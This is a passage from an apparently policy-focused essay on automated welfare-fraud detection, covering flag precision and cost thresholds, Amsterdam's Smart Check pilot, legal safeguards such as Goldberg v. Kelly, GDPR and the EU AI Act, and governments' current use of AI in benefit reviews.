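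Nearly everyone in the control group is entitled to their money, so the agency should keep paying them while it checks. Random checks can also be light. The Department for Work and Pensions used to make every new claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving a Universal Credit loan, and now reviews a random selection of loan requests. HMRC chose the 200,000 claimants in its Child Benefit pilot at random but investigated only those with a match in the travel data, so it could measure precision but not how many cases it missed.

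### Setting the threshold by cost

Once an agency has a rough idea of how likely a flag is to be right, it can work out whether acting on the flag does more good than harm. Let *M* be the loss it avoids by catching an ineligible person, and *W* the harm it does by flagging an eligible one, including the harm to that person. If the chance that somebody is ineligible is *p*, acting gains *p* × *M* on average and costs (1 − *p*) × *W*. The gain is larger when:

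*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

The same condition determines how strong the evidence must be. At a base rate *b*, the likelihood ratio must exceed (1 − *b*) / *b* × *W* / *M*. If the base rate is 2%, this threshold is 49 times the cost ratio *W* / *M*.

The cost of a wrong flag depends on what the agency does next. The figures below are invented and assume that catching an overpayment saves £1,000. The last column refers to the earlier example of a risk score with four possible thresholds.

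| What a flag leads to | Cost of a wrong flag | Chance of ineligibility needed | Lowest threshold worth using |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official opens the file | £50 | 5% | Middle |
| A letter demands documents | £250 | 20% | High |
| Payments stop | £1,000 | 50% | Very high |
| A finding of fraud | £10,000 | 91% | None |

The agency has to apply the test to the extra flags that a lower threshold adds, because these are less likely to be correct than the average flag. Going from the high threshold to the middle one adds 6,000 correct flags and 34,300 wrong ones. Only 15% of the added flags are correct, which is below the 20% needed to justify a letter, even though the average for all flags is 27%. An agency that looked only at the average would send tens of thousands of extra letters that together did more harm than good.

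An agency that acts on fraud flags implicitly weighs the harm of a false accusation against the harm of a missed overpayment, even if its officials object that a wrongly accused family's distress cannot be quantified. In Northern Ireland, HMRC stopped payments based on a match that was right 10% of the time. That made sense only if wrongly stopping a family's money did less than a ninth as much harm as missing an overpayment.

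### What missed fraud costs

The pandemic showed how large the loss from missed fraud can be. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, estimated in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that criminals took $100 billion to $135 billion from American unemployment insurance. Its staff reviewed a sample of payments, matched them to other federal databases and modelled claims and economic conditions. The Department of Labor objected that the estimate was probably too high, but GAO stood by it. An earlier report, also titled *Unemployment Insurance*, had put the fraud at over $60 billion by extrapolating from the low end of the department's fraud rate for the regular programme, and had urged caution about the figure.

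States found very little of this fraud. By May 2023, they had reported $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion, and the amount recovered was about 1% of what GAO estimates criminals took. When money is this hard to recover, stopping a payment before it goes out is worth far more than trying to get it back later. This raises *M* and lowers the precision an agency needs before it acts.

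The base rate was also much higher than in ordinary times. If 13% of claims had been fraudulent, the middle of GAO's range for the share of money paid, 73% of the flags raised by the software in the example would have been correct, instead of 27%. The safeguards therefore allow an agency to act firmly in an emergency, but it has to know that it is in one. A thousand random checks would have measured a rate of 13% to within about two points either way. The emergency also raised *W*, for example for the honest claimants whose payments California froze.

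### Who bears the harm of a false accusation

The calculation goes wrong if the agency leaves out harm to other people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, modelled an institution, such as a lender, that decides who qualifies for something and can audit what applicants tell it. In their model, applicants know the audit policy in advance, and those who don't qualify cheat if the gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by what they would lose if caught.

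For example, a person who spends £200 to falsely claim a £1,000 benefit gains £800 if they aren't caught. If the penalty is £1,000, being caught costs them £2,000, the benefit plus the penalty, so detecting 40% of false claims is enough to deter cheating. If audits wrongly accuse honest people a tenth as often as they catch cheats, 4% of honest applicants face an accusation. Above 40% detection, nobody is left to deter, so extra audits only harm honest people. If audits and penalties are severe enough, honest people stop applying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that accuracy has a single peak, at the level of auditing that just deters cheating, provided the gain from deterrence outweighs the wrong accusations.

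The agency could achieve the same deterrence with a £9,000 penalty and 8% detection. Honest applicants would still lose £80 on average, but 0.8% of them would lose £10,000 instead of 4% losing £2,000. In the model, harm grows faster than the loss, which is plausible, since a family may manage to repay £2,000 but lose its home over £10,000. Detection costs money, so an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations always prefers the largest penalty it can impose and as little detection as possible. The best mix for society has a moderate penalty, and if cheating becomes more tempting, the best response is more detection rather than a bigger penalty.

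The researchers tested this theoretical result only in simulations, and they assume that each person deals with the institution once and knows its policy. Michigan demanded up to four times the overpayment while investigating very little, much as the model predicts, but one case can't confirm it. The model also leaves out two reasons for benefit agencies to rely on detection. Penalties don't deter honest mistakes, and they don't reach gangs that claim benefits in stolen names.

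### A second source before any action

If the agency can't make its software more accurate, it can add evidence. In the example of a million claimants, an equally accurate second check with unrelated errors would cut the wrong flags to 2,450, as before, and confirm 16,200 of the 18,000 correct flags. Precision would rise from 27% to 87%. The agency would miss 1,800 more ineligible people, but for each of them it would avoid wrongly flagging about 26 eligible people.

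Most of this gain depends on the two checks making unrelated errors. The correlation between their errors is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both checks always make the same mistakes. If each check wrongly flags a share *f* of eligible people and the correlation is *r*, the second check repeats a share *f* + *r* × (1 − *f*) of the first one's wrong flags.

| Correlation between errors | Wrong flags repeated | Wrong flags left | Precision |
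|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2,450 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 7,105 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 11,760 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 25,725 | 39% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between the errors of two checks undoes about half of the improvement from adding the second. Two checks that use the same tax file will share its errors, and so will an official who reviews a flag by reading the file the software used. The agency can measure the overlap by running both checks on people it has already cleared and counting how many fail both.

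A second source can also be independent but weak. In HMRC's pilot, payroll records cleared only 527 of the 1,938 parents whom the travel match had wrongly flagged, since many parents living in Britain are self-employed or have no job. If the records cleared nobody who had really left, a missing payroll record had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and raised precision from 54% to 61%. HMRC has since looked at border entry records, self-assessment tax returns, benefit files and credit reference data, but according to the National Audit Office it has not yet found another source that reliably improves its judgement of where people live. An agency without such a source has to ask the claimant, and it should keep paying the benefit while it waits for an answer.

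### Growing in steps

HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks of its 2025 rollout. It then raised the weekly number from 268 to 5,240 in six weeks, according to National Audit Office figures. When the increase began, only about half of the first claimants had reached the one-month deadline for a reply, so HMRC could not have known how the cases would turn out. It was monitoring complaints, but only for Child Benefit as a whole, and these did not rise.

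A stopping rule prevents this. Before starting, the agency writes down the size of each step, the lowest precision it will accept and what it will do if the results fall short. For example, it might open 200 cases, wait until it has decided all of them, and continue only if at least 100 were correctly flagged. If the true precision is 61%, as in HMRC's pilot, this rule will stop the scheme by mistake less than 1% of the time. If the true precision is 40%, close to that of the rollout, the rule will let the scheme continue less than 1% of the time. Waiting for every decision matters because eligible people tend to answer first.

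Smaller steps give less reliable results. With 50 cases and a minimum of 25, the agency would stop a good scheme about 4% of the time and continue a bad one about 10% of the time. Over ten such steps, a good scheme would have about a one in three chance of being stopped unnecessarily. That is tolerable if stopping means that staff pause to look for a fault, because a pause causes some delay, while a mistaken expansion takes away thousands of families' income.

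The rule should also apply separately to any group for whom the data may be weaker. When HMRC restarted enquiries in March 2026, it at first left out everyone in Northern Ireland. In April it brought back those who had travelled somewhere other than Ireland, once their results looked like those of claimants elsewhere in the UK. At the same time it raised new enquiries from 50 to 100 a week.

### Recording silence as silence

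None of these measurements work if the agency records outcomes badly. Suppose it closes 1,000 flagged cases. Evidence shows that 400 people were ineligible and 400 were eligible, and the other 200 never replied. Precision is 60% if the agency counts silence as fraud, 50% if it leaves out the people who didn't reply, and 40% if it assumes they were all eligible.

It can narrow this range by picking 100 of the 200 silent people at random and trying much harder to reach them, by telephone, through a relative or with a visit. If 20 of them turn out to be eligible, the eligible share of all 200 is probably between 13% and 29%, which puts precision between 54% and 57%. This takes 100 careful enquiries and also finds 20 people who should get their money back.

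The agency needs separate codes for fraud, claimant error, agency error and cases that ended without a reply, and it must correct the record when somebody wins an appeal. Otherwise, a risk score trained on those records will repeat their mistakes. For example, if the files count silence as fraud, the score will flag the kind of people who don't answer letters, such as those who have recently moved.

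### Publishing errors by group

An agency should publish, for each group it can identify, how many people it flagged, how often the flags were right and what share of eligible people it flagged. The last figure, the false positive rate, has to come from the random control group. To tell a rate of 5% from one of 10%, the agency needs about 400 eligible people from each group, so it may have to combine several years of checks for small minorities.

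Officials often reply, as the Dutch government did over SyRI, that publication would help fraudsters. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a freedom of information exemption to withhold its loan model's data, its design and the number of referrals. There is a reasonable case for hiding the exact features used in a score, because fraudsters who knew them could change their answers. But that isn't a reason to hide error rates, which wouldn't help fraudsters work out what to change.

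### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed much of this advice before most agencies had considered it. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker checks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would do the caseworker's initial screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

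The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and left out sex, age, nationality and postcode. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer, who checked whether the case was worth investigating. If it was, another official investigated and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms.

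The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out results for this first version:

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
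| Wrong flags as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60% | 67% |

The city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of all the people in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure the model was unfair to people without Dutch citizenship, and it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to investigate Dutch nationals and women without cause.

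To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in its training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared. But full-time parents, whom the model already flagged wrongly more often than others, fared worse than before, and the city had not tested for that. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), a simulation study of this technique, warns that its side effects don't show up in overall accuracy or in measures of equal treatment. It advises developers to compare each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

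In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were right about as often as theirs. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

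A random control group might have exposed the main weakness earlier. Over half of the training cases had merited investigation, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious, while the city flagged only about 7% of people in normal work. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was probably too low. A score of 0.56 means a slightly better than even chance that a case merits investigation if half of all cases do, but the same evidence means a chance of only about 9% if 7% do. The published figures also imply that a flag from the first version had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7 for Dutch citizens and 1.4 for others, though the model might have done better on ordinary applicants than on people whom caseworkers already suspected.

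The evidence of bias in the pilot is less clear. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. This gives some support to Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot and wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The model's failure to beat the caseworkers is harder to excuse, since it was built to do that.

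Critics objected long before there were any results. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel*, the city's account of the consultation, praises the council's "valuable input" but leaves out its request to stop. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the bias could not be fixed. He argued that a model that treats migrants fairly on average may still discriminate against migrant women, or against those in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases are hard to detect. He also questioned whether a government should judge people by how others behaved in the past. Elisabeth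 IJmker, a city council member, said the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says many of these objections apply equally to caseworkers. By dropping the model, the city returned to a process its own tests had found biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old system discriminates and says her group has always said so, but she did not see that as a reason to add a computer to it. Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser, now says the city will not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

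The city's register entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but in September 2025 it still described the model as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer to most groups. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

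## Procedural and legal safeguards

Even after a second independent check, some eligible people remain under suspicion, and what happens to them depends on the procedure that follows the flag. Most of the protections they need already exist in some country's law, and a few were in force in the places where agencies wrongly accused people.

### Notice that arrives

Michigan posted accusations to online accounts that many former claimants had stopped opening. In a similar case, *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), Arkansas sent a homeowner two certified letters about unpaid property tax and sold his house after the post office returned both unclaimed. The US Supreme Court held that a state that learns its notice has not arrived must take further reasonable steps, such as sending ordinary post or leaving a notice on the door. The same duty arguably applies to an agency that can see that nobody has opened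 its message. The ruling came seven years before Michigan launched MiDAS, but people can hardly enforce a right to notice while they don't know they have been accused.

The notice also has to make sense to the person who reads it. An agency can test this by sending a draft letter to a few hundred people it already knows to be eligible and counting how many manage to clear themselves.

### The reason for the flag

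Dutch officials who reviewed childcare claims didn't know why the risk model had flagged a claim, so they could not have told the parents. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's highest court interpreted this right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company whose automated assessment had led a phone company to refuse a woman a €10-a-month contract. The court said Dun & Bradstreet had to explain clearly how it had used her data to reach its result, and that a formula alone was not enough. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

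In the United States, claimants have had to sue to find out how formulas set their benefits. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for disabled adults and at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. Once the claimants' lawyers had the formula, they could examine the data behind it. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge found that the data was too flawed to support the budgets and that the state's notices gave people too little information to challenge their budgets.

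Britain relies on a public register of the algorithms that government bodies use. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the register holds 125 records, all but nine of them released since the start of 2025. The DWP redacted 17 fields in its record for the Universal Credit advances model, including how much data the model uses, how the department collects it and who it shares it with. Government guidance calls for publication, but no law requires it. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that nobody can appeal against these redactions, although the department justifies them by exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act, which has a complaints process. The register describes only the tools, so it doesn't show claimants whether one flagged them.

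The department's fear of tipping off fraudsters is a much stronger reason to hide a score's features and thresholds than to hide the facts of one case. If an official tells a mother that a flight on 3 May prompted the enquiry, she learns nothing new about the flight. A regulator or judge can examine the secret parts in private, as in the Austrian case.

### Payment until a decision

In 2025 HMRC suspended Child Benefit payments before asking recipients any questions. American law has forbidden this for benefits based on need since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had been stopping welfare payments before offering a full hearing. The Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first, because stopping the money might deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live" while he waited. The city had to give its reasons in advance and let recipients speak, present evidence,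 bring a lawyer and question hostile witnesses. An impartial official then had to make a decision based only on evidence from the hearing and state the grounds for it.

Justice Hugo Black, one of three dissenters, objected that if agencies could not stop payments quickly, they would investigate applicants exhaustively before paying them anything, and people in need would wait longer. Agencies still worry about paying ineligible people during a slow process. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people who each receive £400 a month, and takes two months to decide their cases. If about 27% of the flags are right, continuing everyone's payments gives about £215,000 to 269 ineligible people, while stopping them withholds about £585,000 from 731 eligible ones. The agency can pay back what it withheld but may never recover what it overpaid, although back payment doesn't undo an eviction. When a claim may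 be in a stolen name, an agency can reasonably hold the payment for the few days it takes to confirm who the claimant is.

The Supreme Court limited *Goldberg* in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), when it allowed the government to stop disability benefits, which do not depend on need, before a hearing. Courts now weigh (1) the person's interest, (2) the risk of a wrong decision and how far more procedure would reduce it, and (3) the cost to the government. For the risk of a wrong decision, the parties in *Mathews* offered error rates ranging from 58.6%, the reversal rate among decisions that reached a hearing, to 3.3% overall. The lower figure counts every unappealed decision as correct. The same assumption in Michigan would have hidden tens of thousands of unsupported findings. An agency could estimate its error rate better by rechecking a random sample of its decisions.

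*Goldberg* offers the least protection when the state demands repayment of past benefits. According to Gilman, a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against Michigan officials in *Cahoo* in 2023. The judges thought it made no sense to let a program decide whether somebody had meant to deceive. But MiDAS had mostly been used to recover past payments rather than stop current ones, and the court held that the officials had not violated any clearly established right.

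A guaranteed hearing protects only people who use it. Nationally, about 45% of people accused of food stamp fraud waive their hearing, and in Colorado 67% do, according to a 2022 study that Gilman cites. Most of the accused have no lawyer.

### Proof by the agency

A hearing also gives little protection if the agency can win with almost no evidence. In food stamp cases, an agency must prove intentional fraud by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". The Colorado researchers found that judges accepted very weak evidence as meeting this standard, such as the person's signature on a 16-page application full of technical questions. A signature does not show that the person understood a question and lied in the answer.

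Gilman wants agencies to stop using the word "fraud" until a human adjudicator has found intent on the balance of probabilities. This would spare many people the stigma of the label, but her proposed standard is lower than the one the Colorado judges were supposed to apply. Whether anyone checks the evidence against the written standard seems to matter more than which standard is written.

A South African court has struck down an automated check partly because it treated weak evidence as conclusive. Since May 2020 the country has paid a Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 (about US$23) a month, to people with almost no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money held for somebody else.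 It used deposits as a substitute for actual income, much as Robodebt used averaged pay, though it refused people grants rather than accusing them of fraud. People could apply and appeal only online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, though some of those who lost the grant may have had real income.

In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the North Gauteng High Court declared several of the grant regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, 2025). He also ordered the government to accept applications in person, and to raise the grant and the income limit over time.

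The two groups that brought the case estimated that the database checks had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals were rejected, according to Roberts (2026). If a third of refusals were wrong and the people who appealed were typical of those refused, a working appeals process would have overturned about a third of the refusals it reviewed. Either the 33% estimate is too high or the appeals process was failing to find the errors.

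The government's main objection is cost. It told the appeal judges that expanding the grant as Twala ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reported. Fairer checks can account for only part of that. The government once estimated the target group at 18.3 million people, and paying all of them R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year, about R46 billion more than paying the 8 million current recipients. The rest must come from larger payments or a higher income limit, which are choices about the size of the welfare state. Courts have good reason to be careful with those choices, but refusing people who meet the existing rules isn't a legitimate way to save money. The campaigners accuse the government of deliberately using administrative barriers to keep spending low, allAfrica reported.

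The case also shows how long an appeal can delay a ruling's effect on the people it concerns. The North Gauteng High Court allowed the government to appeal against the whole judgment because the case affects almost 30% of the population. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. It had still not ruled three months later (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

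### A reviewer who can say no

Human review adds little if the reviewer has to apply the software's own rules, as Michigan's investigators did. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it seriously affects them. A government can pass a law allowing such decisions, but the law must contain suitable safeguards for the people affected.

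Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency can avoid it by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. In December 2023 the EU's highest court made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a benefit risk score might fall under Article 22 when officials almost always follow it. The Dutch court left that question open in the SyRI case.

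The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's rules on automated decisions. It replaced the general ban inherited from the EU with permission for most such decisions, but kept tighter limits for those that use sensitive data such as health records. Whoever makes an automated decision must tell the person affected, who can respond, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Trendall writes that the Act strengthened people's rights, which is true of the duty to inform them. But a human intervenes only after the decision and only if the person asks, so this safeguard would not have helped the people in Michigan who never opened their messages.

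A second British law of the same year, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, lets the DWP require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and seem to break the rules, for example by holding more than £16,000, the savings limit for Universal Credit. A large balance may belong to someone else, as a South African deposit may. Ministers promised Parliament that an official would make every decision, and the Act provides for an independent reviewer to report on the power each year. The reviewer should compare how often officials clear the accounts that banks report with how often a careful recheck of a random sample clears them. If the recheck clears a much larger share, officials are approving matches instead of judging them.

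### An appeal that pauses collection

Michigan took people's wages and tax refunds while their appeals were still open. The CARES Act of 2020 prohibited this for the extra unemployment benefits that Congress created in the pandemic. A state could not recover an overpayment until it had given notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and its decision had become final. Although the law was clear, claimants said that Michigan collected anyway. The $55 million settlement came in 2025, years after the state took the money. Agencies might comply more reliably if the collection software could not act on a debt with an open appeal, which is a simple rule to program.

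Some people will appeal only to put off paying, but if a debt went unnoticed for years until a computer found it, the agency can usually wait a few more weeks for a hearing before collecting it. The delay becomes long mainly when the agency or tribunal has too few staff to hear appeals promptly.

Britain's fraud Act gives the DWP a new power to recover debts directly from the bank accounts of people who have left the benefit system. The department must first look at the person's bank statements, give notice and allow time for objections, and it may not take so much that the person cannot meet essential living costs. These steps would have helped Kevin Grifka, the Michigan electrician who lost $9,000, only if the notice had reached him.

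### Correcting every similar case

Australian tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaged income as evidence of debt, but the government kept using it against other people. In October 2024, Australia replaced that tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal. A senior panel of the new tribunal can hear cases of wider importance, and other members must take its decisions into account. The tribunal's president can also report systemic problems to ministers. These powers should make it harder for an agency to keep losing the same argument in private for two years, but a decision in one person's case still does not cancel anyone else's debt.

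British law limits how much a successful appeal helps other claimants. Under section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, when a court finds that the department has misread the law, other claimants generally can't collect arrears for the period before the ruling. The rule protects the budget from large, unexpected bills, but it also means that the longer a department defends a mistake, the less it has to pay in arrears.

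Class actions can correct many cases together, as they did for Robodebt, but only if a judge agrees that the cases are alike enough. In *Cahoo* the judge refused to allow one because the claimants' experiences differed too much. A few individuals continued the suit, and the vendors settled with them for $180,000.

### Rules for the system itself

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that hearings suit a system in which officials apply published rules to one person at a time. When programmers translate the rules into code, they can change them by mistake and without public debate, and the software then applies the altered rules to everybody. In Colorado, programmers had built hundreds of incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron proposed that agencies release their source code, test it, record the rules behind each decision, and train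 hearing officers to recognise that computers make mistakes.

Gilman agrees that hearings are essential but thinks they are not enough on their own. A hearing officer sees one file and is unlikely to find a fault in the training data, and a ruling comes years after the harm. She reports that Aziz Huq would focus on better design and lawsuits against whole systems, while Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend the individual's right to contest a decision as a matter of human dignity. Gilman partly agrees with both sides but thinks Kaminski and Urban are too optimistic about real hearings. The Michigan figures support her position, since the appeals system overturned most of the findings that reached it but left tens of thousands of others in place.

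Her proposals would add enforceable standards of accuracy, testing before launch, and published rates of accusations, appeals and wrong flags. She also wants lawmakers to write benefit rules as code that computers can run directly, so that programmers don't have to interpret them. This could prevent errors like Colorado's, and might have exposed Robodebt earlier, since someone would have had to write the step of dividing annual income by 26 into a law that called for fortnightly income. Her plan to fine vendors for baseless accusations is harder to apply. It would be fairer to fine them for missing a promised error rate, because a fine for each wrong flag would punish them for a low base rate, which they can't control.

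Testing before launch is not routine. Around 2023, the Public Law Project complained that the DWP was using a model to refer claimants for investigation before concluding that the model was fair. The department said it did not want to give more detail on how it would prevent unfair effects.

Negligence lawsuits might give governments a financial reason to design systems carefully. *Challenging a ‘Hurt First, Fix Later’ Algorithmic System* (Qian, 2026) starts from *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which young offenders escaped from their supervisors and damaged some yachts. The House of Lords accepted that choosing a relaxed regime was a matter of policy, but held that the officers still had to supervise the boys with reasonable care. On this view, a government would be free to look for overpayments but liable for doing so carelessly. To extend that duty to a system's design, Qian relies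 on *Dutton v Bognor Regis* (1972), which the House of Lords overruled in 1990. The Robodebt class action included a negligence claim but settled before any court ruled on it.

Australia's Royal Commission asked for a general law on automated decisions. It wanted a clear route to review, plain-language information for the people affected, expert scrutiny of the algorithms and a body to audit them. The government accepted this in November 2023, and a public consultation on the design closed in January 2025. A narrower duty begins on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will then have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their software uses in decisions that significantly affect people. Someone who receives a debt notice will be able to learn from the policy that the agency uses such software, but not how it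 was used in their case.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes requirements on systems before they flag anyone. Its "high-risk" category includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include systems that only flag applications for possible fraud, even if a human then decides, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The Act exempts fraud detection from its rules on credit scoring, but not from its rules on benefits. The draft also excludes tax remission, so an agency that helps families through the tax system may face fewer duties than one that pays them directly.

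An authority using a high-risk system will have to keep logs, have trained people oversee it, assess its effects on people's rights and tell those affected. A person can also ask for an explanation of the part the system played in a decision. These duties don't yet apply. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

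| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as some kinds of social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, including benefits |

The delay happened because the standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards, and by October 2026 they had published only one. Article 111 of the European Union's AI Act gives systems that public authorities already use longer to comply, until 2 August 2030. The French family benefits score in use since January 2026 could therefore run for more than four years before it has to comply, unless its developers change it significantly. The GDPR applies to it in the meantime.

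The Act's definition of AI creates a larger gap because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's division by 26 would probably fall outside the definition, as would much of MiDAS. Claimants in those cases would have had to rely on ordinary administrative law, which already required the agency to prove the debt.

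## What more capable AI changes

Robodebt and MiDAS ran on fixed rules and simple arithmetic. Governments are now adding software that learns from past cases or reads documents. The new software can correct some of the older systems' mistakes, but it also makes it easy to suspect many more people.

### What governments use now

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. The department says staff will make every decision. The test is part of Targeted Case Reviews, a programme that has checked existing claims for mistakes since 2022. PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reports that the government has extended the programme to 2031 and planned similar reviews of Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer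 pensioners.

Nearly six weeks before the news of the test, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of the referrals proved right, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. Her answer is compatible with the test because a review is not a fraud investigation, but a review can still end in a debt. The department's experience with its Advances Model is another reason to publish results. The department has admitted that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect", and Trendall reports that it plans to publish an assessment of the model's effectiveness this year.

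The US federal government wants to combine data on claimants. *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud* (Weidinger, 2026) argues that this should cover temporary recession programmes as well as permanent ones, and cites a pandemic unemployment programme in which 36% of payments were improper. *Trump administration asks court for SNAP judgment against the state of Michigan* (Carmody, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration asked a court to make Michigan and three other states hand over five years of data on applicants for food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Ohio and Georgia, both governed by Republicans, dispute the flags that federal officials raise and call the federal inspector's method fundamentally flawed, according to Raw Story's *Red states call out the Trump Administration for its foul food-stamp program* (2026). Ohio initially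 faced $59.7 million in flagged payments.

States have a financial reason to buy AI for food stamps. Under a 2025 law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to pay in full. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The rate doesn't count eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away, so a state that adjusts its software to lower the rate has a reason to set the threshold for a flag too low.

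Michigan now uses an AI case reader, MiCARA, to look for inconsistencies before staff approve an application. Nevada spent about $1 million on software that gives each case a risk score, West Virginia has bought the same product, and Florida has set aside $4 million. Australia has been more cautious since Robodebt. Its benefits agency has described possible uses of machine learning for fraud and debt, but iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases* reports that they were a "long, long way" from being ready.

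A ranking model orders cases for staff to review, while an AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as reading a file, questioning the claimant and drafting a decision.

| What the software does | Examples | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks cases for staff to check | Advances Model in Britain, Nevada's risk score | In use |
| Ranks existing Universal Credit claims for review | The DWP's new model | In testing |
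| Reads files or forms and flags problems | Michigan's case reader | In use |
| Answers claimants' questions | Medicaid chatbots in some US states | Starting |
| Questions suspects, drafts findings or hears appeals | None announced by these agencies | Not in use |

Michigan's reader comes closest to an agent, but it stops at flagging discrepancies. It runs on Google's Vertex AI, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Vertex AI offers both language models and other kinds of machine learning, so it's unclear which Michigan uses. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the reader finds the cases most likely to contain a payment error, and then that it finds those "most likely for fraud". Most payment errors are honest mistakes, and Michigan's unemployment agency had confused errors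 with fraud when it used MiDAS.

### What a document reader could fix

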